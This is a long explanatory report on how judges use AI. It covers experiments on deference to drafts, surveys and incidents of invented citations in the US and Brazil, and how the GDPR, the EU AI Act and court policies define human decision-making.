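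To measure how much judges defer to drafts, researchers would have to vary the outcome the draft proposes. They could give judges the same rent files with no draft, a draft favouring the landlord or a draft favouring the tenant. Suppose the landlord wins 60 per cent of cases without a draft, 75 per cent when the draft favours the landlord and 40 per cent when it favours the tenant. The result would then depend on which side the draft favoured in about 35 cases out of 100.

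The judges in this example would still override a quarter of the landlord's drafts and 40 per cent of the tenant's. An inspector who saw only those rates would conclude that the judges were thinking for themselves. High rates of override or agreement therefore don't prove whether judges are deciding independently or deferring to the drafts.

### Language models given judges' cases

If drafts did come to settle cases, the results would depend on how the model decides. Posner and Saran have tested this by giving language models cases that other researchers had earlier put to human judges. (Eric Posner is a law professor in Chicago, and a different person from Richard Posner, the judge who criticised staff attorneys' memoranda.)

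*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used material from an appeal before the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn had earlier asked 31 US federal judges whether to uphold an army chief's conviction for aiding war crimes. They varied two details. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed towards reversing it. Some read about a defendant who regretted the war and worked for reconciliation afterwards, and others about one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

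The defendant's attitude after the war had no obvious bearing on the legal question. Yet the judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant man, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. Law students in a later experiment followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. Its decisions resembled the students' decisions. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while about 40 per cent of the judges did. Instructions to decide more like a federal judge did not change this pattern. The model worked from summaries of the trial judgment and precedent because the full texts were too long for it.

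None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a reader of those opinions would have thought that legal argument alone had produced the result. Written reasons can leave out the real cause of a decision even when a person writes them, which matters for any human-review requirement that relies on them as evidence of how someone decided.

*Silicon Formalism* used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger was severely injured in a car crash, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

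In half the versions the case was in Wyoming, where courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half it was in South Dakota, where courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties had lived. They also varied the location of the crash and which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions.

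The judges' decisions matched the outcome that the experimenters considered legally correct 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5, one of the most advanced models when Posner and Saran ran the test, reached that outcome in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Older or smaller models scored between 50 and 92 per cent, so conclusions about what language models can do in court go out of date quickly.

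The judges' decisions were less random than the 52 per cent figure makes them look. They applied the Kansas cap in 31 per cent of cases, while the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. The judges departed from the expected result more often under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran doubt that all of these departures were errors, since the standard arguably let a judge choose either state's law.

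Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down caps on non-economic damages. The Kansas court did so in 2019, shortly after the judges had taken part in the experiment. It therefore soon shared the objection that had made some of those judges look careless about the law. A model that applied the cap perfectly would have followed the law as it stood in 2018 more closely, but it would have done nothing to prompt the change.

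If such a model effectively decided cases, litigants would probably get more consistent results, and their personal appeal would matter less. They would also lose some of the leeway that judges use to reach outcomes the judges consider just. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept a machine judge that they could not influence through appointments. But a court can adopt drafting software without asking voters whether they accept one, because the human judge stays in office.

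The bail and sentencing data also suggest what full automation would change. In the Dane County cases with the score hidden, the formula recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people, and the judge set it for 25 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did, and so would Llama3, an open language model given the same basic facts. Llama3 is now an old model, however, and it did not receive the lawyers' arguments. In Virginia, young defendants would have fared worst if judges had always followed the score.

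These comparisons have limits. Posner and Saran acknowledge that running one model repeatedly is more like asking one person many times than polling a group. The federal judges in the car crash experiment had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they may do better in their own courts. Following a clear rule in a prepared file is also easier than working out what happened between a landlord and a tenant who tell different stories.

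### Effects that build up over years

The theories of gradual change concern habits that form over years, but most experiments treat a person's tenth decision with a machine the same as their thousandth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they get used to the tool.

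Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose caseworkers decide 80 per cent of claims correctly without a tool. With the tool, they reach 88 per cent on the first day but fall to 84 per cent after two years of use. If the office then withdraws the tool, they get only 74 per cent right.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the tool against never using it | +8 points |
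| Habituation | Long use against first use | −4 points |
| Global | Long use against never using it | +4 points |
| Skilling | Tool withdrawn after long use against never using it | −6 points |

A one-day trial would measure a gain of 8 points. A longer one might measure the lasting gain of 4 points, and the office would reasonably keep the tool. Neither trial would show that the staff had become worse at doing the job alone. To detect this, Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and withdrawing the tool at different times for different people, while other groups use it throughout or never.

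The Dane County trial alternated between cases with and without the score, so it could not measure these effects well. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues looked for signs that seeing the score in one case affected later ones. They found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect. The declining use of the score in Virginia is some evidence against growing dependence, though only for a simple tool that saved judges little work.

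The effect on skills most directly affects whether an institution could reverse a change. Dutch councils still knew how to run a paper election, but if a court's judges had signed machine-written orders for ten years, few of them might still be able to work through a disputed file as quickly as before.

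## Surveys and incidents: how far judges use AI now

Experiments on how judges respond to AI output can't show how many judges use AI. Courts seldom publish figures on this, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of judges. The best American survey used a random sample of federal judges.

### A random sample of federal judges

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues randomly selected 502 judges from 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). They emailed the selected judges a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 replied.

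The questionnaire named 12 products. About 62 per cent of the judges had used at least one of them in their work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. The most widely used was the AI research tool in the legal database Westlaw, at 38.4 per cent, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6 per cent.

| What judges used AI for | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
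| Drafting letters, emails and other papers not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two rows represent two judges each. The questionnaire did not define "make decisions", so the two judges who chose it may have meant anything from a scheduling question to a verdict. Taken at face value, the table shows judges using AI much more often to find and read material than to write rulings.

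Each judge also sets the rules for the clerks and interns in her office, known as her chambers. A third of the judges allowed staff to use AI, including 7.4 per cent who encouraged it. Another 17.6 per cent discouraged it without a formal ban, 20.4 per cent formally banned it, and 24.1 per cent had no official policy. The rest had no staff.

These labels describe practice only loosely. One judge who formally prohibited AI let clerks use it for research in Westlaw, while another who encouraged it had a firm policy against AI-written orders. A third wrote that the judiciary had approved almost no AI tools and that he or she personally used what Westlaw offered. This resembles layering, because the new tool arrived inside a product that chambers already had. However, one judge was still waiting for permission to use it.

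The federal courts' Administrative Office issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but declined to publish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Approval therefore depends largely on individual judges, whose own time the tools would save.

### How much 112 answers can show

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. It covers only random sampling error and is valid only if the judges who replied resemble those who did not.

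The response rate was 22.3 per cent, so the possible error is large. Of the 112 judges who replied, 69 had used AI. If none of the 390 others had, the true share in the sample would be 14 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 91 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but if the judges who didn't reply used AI at half the rate of those who did, the share would be 38 per cent, too low to support "most federal judges". The survey could also understate use, because a judge who relies on AI may not want to say so, even in confidence.

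The answers were inconsistent. When the questionnaire asked about particular tasks, 51 per cent of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", yet fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the listed products, three of them every week. Some may have thought their use too slight to count. Others may not have regarded a Westlaw feature as AI, since Jaitley and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined. One judge reported using no AI tools but receiving research from a spouse who used them.

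The survey's timing may have made judges more guarded in their answers. About six weeks before it opened, a Senate committee had published letters in which two federal judges admitted that the use of AI had led to errors in their rulings. One respondent wrote that a judge who published an opinion with invented citations would have to seriously consider resigning.

The figures are weakest on staff, who do much of the drafting. Judges reported that 39.8 per cent of chambers had staff who used AI for legal research, but some said they did not know what their staff did. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss such use than to report it wrongly. The questions also covered only people in a judge's own chambers, which leaves out the appeals courts' central staff attorneys, and only six appeals judges replied.

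The survey is also a year old. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* reported that federal judges were increasingly trying AI for jury instructions, summaries of a case's history and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge in Florida had used it during a hearing to research a point that came up.

Interviews add detail but don't give a better idea of how common any of this is. For *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers working with the National Center for State Courts interviewed 13 state and federal judges in late 2025. All of them used generative AI, but the researchers had chosen them as early adopters, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. The judges found it most useful for administrative work and speeches, though some also used it to summarise long filings or to draft.

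### Two rulings that went wrong

The two judges who wrote to the Senate were Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi. In the summer of 2025, each issued a ruling that contained invented material. Litigants pointed out the errors, and both judges withdrew their rulings, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, then asked them whether AI was responsible.

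Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. The resulting order quoted passages that did not exist. In a part of the letter quoted by the news site FedScoop, Neals wrote that the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policies of both his chambers and the law school. He had banned generative AI in research and drafting only verbally, and has since put the ban in writing.

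Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case file. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several rounds of review, but an early draft skipped them and entered the public record on 20 July as a temporary restraining order, a short-term court order that bars someone from doing something. The defendants asked him to correct it, and he replaced it three days later. A second clerk must now check every draft before he receives it, and staff must attach a printed copy of each case the draft cites.

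As far as the letters show, staff in both chambers started using AI without the judge's specific approval. Neals had a rule, and the intern broke it. In his letter, Wingate mentions neither a rule on his clerks' use of AI nor having allowed this clerk to use Perplexity, and he attributes the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". The two judges chose different remedies. A ban works only if staff obey it or somebody catches them, whereas a second reader can catch an invented case whether a person or a tool produced it. With either remedy, the judge still wouldn't know how far a tool had shaped a draft that contained no mistakes.

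Wingate at first described the errors as "clerical". According to MeriTalk, Grassley objected that they were substantive and undermined confidence in how the court had reached its decision. Wingate answered that he had meant a failure to confirm information, rather than errors in the core legal reasoning or the result. Outsiders cannot check whether this is true, because the letter does not explain which parts of the draft came from Perplexity.

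Grassley was less interested in which employee had done it. In a later speech, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he argued that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. By that standard, the judge is responsible however little of the work she did.

Both cases came to light because the rulings contained false statements that the parties could look up and had reason to challenge. If the clerk and the intern had checked every quotation, the orders would have looked like any others. Incidents therefore reveal careless use but almost no skilled use. Incidents may even become rarer as AI tools make up fewer cases, while judges rely on those tools more.

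Outsiders learn about skilled use mainly when judges choose to describe it. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, told Bloomberg Government that she used AI for work ranging from routine tasks to first drafts of orders. She also warned other judges that interns who learned to write with AI may arrive thinking it is allowed. Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas judge who co-wrote the survey, wrote 130 pages of findings in the usual way and then had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from the public filings. He estimated that with such tools the parties could have received a checked ruling in two months instead of ten.

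### Brazil's official figures

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, lists 157 AI projects across 43 courts in its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). Courts had started 128 of these in 2024 or 2025, and 92 were in regular use. The tasks of 56 projects included generating text such as draft rulings and orders.

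The CNJ issued national rules on AI in February 2025. By the time of the count, courts had not assessed the risk of 40 projects or checked 61 for compliance with the rules. Many projects were still in development, so these figures do not prove that courts were using unchecked systems. Courts had published performance reports for only 13 projects and had no reports, even internal ones, for 70. They had discontinued only one project, whose function a court in Rio de Janeiro decided to build into another AI system.

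Counts of organisations that use AI are a poor measure of how much judges use it. In CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), 33 of 51 courts reported having AI in operation, but information technology staff filled in 78 per cent of the forms. Camargo's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (2026) reported a survey that found AI in 94 per cent of judicial bodies. Such counts give a court with one public chatbot the same weight as a court that drafts every order by machine.

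Surveys of individuals come closer to showing how much judges use AI. Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros* (2026) reports that about half of the Brazilian judges and court staff who answered a 2024 CNJ survey had used generative AI. Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that new CNJ data showed a sharp rise in judges' use. Only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclosed when they used it.

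Judges and their assistants use commercial AI products as well as official ones. Galf (2026) interviewed several of them for the newspaper Folha in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*. The state court of Minas Gerais has its own drafting tool, which records the judge, the case and the instructions given to the AI. An assistant in one chambers there said colleagues kept using ChatGPT and similar tools without reporting it, although the CNJ's rules require judges to tell their court about private tools.

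Another assistant, in a chambers where the judge encouraged AI, said that a colleague's output and errors had both risen sharply and that nobody above him reviewed the work carefully. The same assistant had seen a judgment that named witnesses who had never been part of the case. As in the American incidents, the court corrected it after a party complained. These are anonymous accounts from single offices, but they describe the kind of use that a count of official projects misses.

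### Measuring whether the machine settled the case

Galf also interviewed two São Paulo judges who use AI to help draft rulings. Guilherme Madeira Dezem reads the file and decides the case before he asks for a draft. He opposes discussing the merits with the AI first because he thinks doing so biases the judge. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho has written a long standard instruction that includes the legal positions he usually takes. In repetitive cases he sometimes gives the AI only that instruction, then he and his staff check the result against the file and correct it.

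Dezem and Corcioli would give the same answer in a survey of AI use, but Dezem reaches a result before the AI writes anything, while in some of Corcioli's cases the AI proposes one first. Corcioli's standard instruction carries his own views into every draft, so he may still be the effective decision-maker in most of those cases, but a survey of tool use cannot show whether he is.

In October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales promised in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI would "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Checking whether a court keeps such a promise would require knowing what the judge thought before seeing the AI's answer.

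Brazil already requires part of the necessary record. According to Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, judges may choose whether to tell the parties that they used generative AI to write a ruling, but courts must log that use automatically in their internal systems. If the logs include the instructions given to the AI, as in Minas Gerais, researchers could sort rulings by whether the user had already chosen a result ("Draft an order dismissing this claim because the debt is too old") or asked the AI to propose one ("analyse this case and propose a decision"). The logs would still miss the use of private tools, and they may not show whether the judge or an assistant typed the instruction.

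A fuller record would have four entries for each case in a random sample:

1. the result the judge favours after reading the parties' own documents, which she notes before opening the draft
2. the draft, with the instruction and the documents the AI received
3. the order she signs
4. a short reason, if the order differs from her first note.

Suppose the invented rent judge does this in 1,000 cases. Her first note matches the draft in 900. In the other 100, she keeps her own result 40 times and adopts the draft's 60 times. Counting only overrides would give a rate of 4 per cent, which looks like near-total deference. The full record shows that she reached the draft's result independently in 900 cases and changed her own result to match it in 60.

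Some of those 60 changes may be improvements, such as those where the draft mentioned a payment she had overlooked. A second judge who read the files without seeing the draft could help separate these from cases where she simply deferred to the draft. She also has to base her first note on the original documents, because if she has read only a machine's summary, the machine has influenced her before the record begins. Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?") that Brazil's rules still leave decisive stages of judging uncontrolled.

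Judges would probably resist a record of their private first thoughts, and a losing party would certainly want to read it. A court could reduce that problem by publishing only totals. In each sampled case, the judge has to read the full file and loses much of the time the drafting tool saves, so the court could sample only one case in twenty.

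## Laws and rulings: what a human-decision requirement covers

A law that reserves decisions for people has to define which part of the work counts as deciding. The judges in the American survey used AI far more for research and reading than for writing rulings, and a rule about decisions may not cover those earlier steps.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (quoted in Lobel 2024, *Automation Rights*). An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a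 contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine proposes. In their guidance on the article, European data protection authorities wrote that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The invented rent judge has both, but whether her involvement is more than a token gesture depends on how she treats 300 drafts a month, and nobody can tell that from her signed orders.

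The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company gave only general information and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it.

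The court considered what effectively determined the decision, not just who formally made it. The same reasoning might cover a drafting program whose orders a judge changes two or three times in 300, but the ruling does not settle this. SCHUFA's score was a probability about a person, produced by an outside company, while the program produces text that a judge can read and rewrite. Article 22 is also harder to enforce against courts because the GDPR, to protect judicial independence, stops data protection authorities from supervising their judicial work. A tenant would probably have to raise the issue on appeal.

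Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened this part of it. Since February 2026, the general restriction on automated decisions has covered only those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and provides human review if they ask. That review can come after the decision, and it is little help to people who are not properly notified, as happened in Michigan.

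### What the EU AI Act requires of court software

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly according to their intended purpose. It lists as high-risk any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The supplier must control the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it and disregard its output. The Act names automation bias as a danger those people need to be aware of.

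A system on the list escapes these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions, and does one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
2. It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
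4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people.

The supplier decides whether its own system is exempt. Under the 2024 text, it must record its reasons and register the system, but it does not need anyone's agreement beforehand. Even a high-risk system for courts needs no outside approval, because the supplier certifies its own compliance. Authorities can inspect the system later and impose penalties. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the AI Act as an example of regulation that enforces caution, but for court software the Act mostly imposes duties on suppliers rather than requiring prior approval.

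Those duties do not apply yet. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as predicting crimes from profiling alone, took effect in February 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, such as those in courts, were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A court that installs drafting software early could therefore depend on it for years before the rules apply, which would make late ratification more likely.

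### Court policies from 2026

Some courts have written stricter rules for themselves. The judiciary of England and Wales describes its approach as "cautious but positive" in a position statement published by Courts and Tribunals Judiciary in October 2026. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. A steering group must assess new products and new uses of AI before they can go ahead. Assessing new uses could catch a change like the one in the invented court, where the program first summarised files and later drafted orders.

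The senior judges in charge of this policy are enthusiastic about AI. Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI and chair of the steering group, uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check their clarity and consistency, but he hinted that letting it write rulings from scratch would go too far (Law360, *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, 2026). Other judges use AI to suggest anonymised versions of rulings they have already written (New Law Journal, *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench*, 2026). The country's most senior civil judge said he expected lawyers and judges to use AI in every aspect of their work (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026).

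Quebec's courts jointly adopted narrower guidelines in September 2026, months after the newspaper La Presse reported that a ruling cited cases that did not exist. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), judges may use generative AI to correct or translate text they have written, handle some administrative work and find information in specified sources. They may not use it if doing so has "the effect or purpose" of determining the legal outcome, interpreting disputed facts or formulating the reasons. This ban covers much more than Article 22, because a summary can affect the outcome even if nobody intended it to.

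However, the Quebec guidelines may be hard to follow. The courts have not approved any secure tool, and judges should not give AI tools their draft judgments or notes on current cases. That rules out much of the text a judge might want to correct with AI.

India has proposed the most elaborate system. The Supreme Court of India took comments on its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) until 15 July, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft in late November. Under the regulations, courts would need written approval before using AI and separate approval for each new purpose. The regulations would also ban risk scores for bail, so Indian courts could not adopt a tool like the one in Dane County.

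The same draft makes it harder to refuse AI tools. It creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and an authority that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons and keep the restriction reasonable. The national body that would approve AI systems would also be responsible for promoting them. Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* links the draft to a backlog of more than 93,000 cases, but also describes a trial court that relied on precedents invented by AI. An association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution in its comments on the draft, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

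The US federal judiciary's attempt to write rules for AI has run into disputes about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI. Officials are close to shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

### One file through five steps

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for three months' rent. The tenant withheld the money because his boiler was broken, and two emails in the file record this. If the judge accepts this defence, the tenant owes much less.

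1. **Sorting.** A program reads the landlord's claim form, labels the case as simple arrears and puts it on a list of ten-minute hearings.
2. **Summary.** A second program states the amount owed and leaves out the emails.
3. **Research.** A third program looks for cases on rent arrears and finds real ones, but none about repairs.
4. **Draft.** A fourth program writes an order for the full amount.
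5. **Signature.** The judge compares the draft with the summary and signs it.

The table applies the rules to each step. Bold type marks where somebody has to approve the tool or its use in advance.

| Step | EU AI Act, once it applies | England and Wales | Quebec | India (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Probably exempt as a procedural task | **Approved tool** | Some administrative work allowed | **Written approval** |
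| Summary | Exempt if it only prepares, high-risk if it interprets facts | **Approved tool**, and the judge checks the output | Finding information allowed, analysing facts banned | **Written approval** |
| Research | High-risk unless it only prepares | **Approved tool** without web access | Only in specified sources, and never as legal authority | **Written approval** |
| Draft | High-risk | **Approved tool** that may not displace the judge's reasoning | Banned for the reasons and outcome | **Specific approval**, because drafting rulings is not a listed use |
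| Signature | A person must be able to override the output | Judge fully accountable | Judge fully responsible | Judge must evaluate the output independently |

The rules are generally strictest about the draft ruling, but by then the tenant's defence is missing. The draft follows correctly from the summary, so the judge finds nothing to override. Under the AI Act, the supplier of the sorting program could conclude in good faith that putting a case on a list does not influence its outcome, and the supplier of the summary program could conclude that its product only prepares for the judge's assessment. Each would assess its own product, and nobody would have to assess how the programs work together. The Indian draft requires approval at more points, but its approvals also concern particular tools and purposes.

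The older English guidance for individual judges addresses this problem more directly. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025), judges must review the evidence themselves and treat AI as a secondary aid. A judge who opened the emails would learn about the boiler. According to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the guidance also makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name and applies to their clerks and assistants. But reading the evidence takes up much of the time that the summary was meant to save, and the signed order would look the same whether or not the judge had read the evidence.

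The Indian draft tells officers to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but weakens this requirement by letting them skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. A separate rule, which nobody may waive, requires a judge to evaluate any AI output on how to decide a case or what sentence to pass. The waiver would therefore matter most for summaries and research, where the rent case went wrong.

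### When judges ask who really decided

A court reviewing a finished ruling can ask whether a person made the decision. In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges heard an urgent appeal about whether two children should stay at their private school while their father pursued another appeal. Shortly before the hearing, the father listed 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's ruling. According to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, some quotations combined passages from different cases, and one authority, cited five times, did not exist.

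One of the three, Ingrid Opperman, wrote a separate concurring opinion about these errors. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) quotes her view that it would breach section 34 of the constitution if "the true decision-maker was a machine". That section gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or similar independent body. Opperman sent her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers so that it could investigate.

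Opperman thus turned the difference between formal and effective decision-makers into a constitutional test. But the result did not depend on the test, because all three judges kept the children in their school, as the acting judge had ordered. The test would also be difficult to apply. An invented citation suggests that somebody used AI carelessly, but it does not show whether the judge had reached a conclusion before using AI.

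South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal had faced a similar question about a human assistant. In 1999 Dario Milo, then a trainee lawyer, drafted an award for an arbitrator, a private judge chosen by the parties. The arbitrator had told Milo his views on the dispute and then revised the draft substantially. The losing company learned of Milo's role from the arbitrator's itemised bill and tried to have the award overturned.

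The appeal court upheld the award because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. It held that an assistant may never take over the decision, and that the question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Milo, who now works on AI disputes at Webber Wentzel, took part in the case he describes.

That test would permit much AI drafting, as long as the judge decides first, as Dezem does in São Paulo. The test resembles the defence of staff-drafted appeals in the United States. But the arbitrator's bill showed who had written the first draft, and both men could have explained how they worked. A judge who uses a private chatbot leaves no billing record, and the chatbot cannot testify about what she thought beforehand.

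Quebec's Superior Court was more willing to conclude that AI had decided a case. Milo writes that in 2026 the court reportedly set aside an arbitrator's award because invented citations showed that he had effectively delegated the decision to AI. The ruling gives other arbitrators a strong reason to check their citations but a weaker reason to decide for themselves, because an arbitrator who adopted an AI's conclusion and corrected its references would leave a court much less evidence.

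### An AI arbitrator chosen by the parties

The American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, has openly given a machine a large role. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. Milo describes how it works.

1. The AI reads what both sides have submitted and summarises it.
2. The parties check the summaries for accuracy.
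3. The AI drafts an award.
4. A trained human arbitrator reviews the draft and finalises it.

The parties, who are the people this arrangement affects, approve it as a whole before it starts. The second step would also have helped the tenant with the broken boiler, who would have noticed that the summary left out his emails. A court could copy that step without letting a machine draft orders.

The final review is less reassuring because the human arbitrator receives a proposed result, as the pathologists in the automation bias experiment did, and may give it too much weight. The parties' consent does not change this risk, but they can take it into account if they know how the review works.

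Consent is also harder to obtain fairly in a public court. A tenant did not choose to be sued, and may agree to let a machine decide the case simply to end the dispute if the wait for a human judge is long. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution does not apply to private arbitration, which is one reason arbitrators and judges may need different rules.

### Whether requiring a human improves decisions

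Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that legislators often add a person to an automated process without thinking about how the two will work together. They cite a count of more than 40 US government policies that require human involvement or oversight in algorithmic decisions. Many such rules fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

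One of the first such lists, written for air traffic control in 1951, assigned routine tasks to machines and tasks that needed improvisation to people. Combining a person with a machine may not give the best of both, because the person may have to watch a machine that is usually right, and people are bad at staying alert for long periods. They may also lose the skills they need to take over.

Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain switched it to manual mode. He did not know that this turned off safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering without realising it. The display showed who was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but later set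 aside almost $500 million to fit its destroyers with a revised version of the system.

Court policies that make the judge responsible for every error could have a similar effect. The judge in the rent case did not choose the sorting program or the ten-minute hearing. Holding her responsible gives her a reason to check the file, but she still lacks the time.

Crootof and colleagues want legislators to state what role the person is supposed to play, such as correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the people affected or being accountable for the result. These roles need different rules. Someone who corrects errors needs time and access to the original evidence, while someone who protects a tenant's dignity may need to meet the tenant. Crootof and colleagues take no common position on whether people or machines should make the decision.

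Lobel thinks the law should sometimes require automated decisions. She thinks legislators judge automation by its failures and forget how often people fail. She proposes comparing humans and machines on performance, scalability and access, transparency, ease of finding errors, capacity to improve and legal liability. Where a machine does better, she argues, people should have a right to an automated decision, and in some cases the law should forbid humans to intervene. When Crootof and colleagues wrote, they knew of no law that did this.

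Her closest example comes from aviation. Aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if they have accurate instruments and use the autopilot. Safety rules can thus require automation, but the pilots stay in the cockpit and can take over. Lobel also supports the California governor's 2023 and 2024 vetoes of bills that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks. He cited evidence that a human override could make the trucks less safe.

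Her comparison is a reasonable test, but the machine does not always do better. Michigan's computer was wrong about fraud far more often when staff took no part, though GPT-5 applied the law more consistently than federal judges in Posner and Saran's car crash experiment. Lobel also writes that risk scores in criminal justice reduce racial bias overall, but the Dane County trial found no significant change in racial disparities.

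A weak human-review requirement can leave people worse off than no requirement. If a quick look by an employee counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer "solely" automated, and the person affected loses the protection of Article 22, even though the machine's output may still determine the result.

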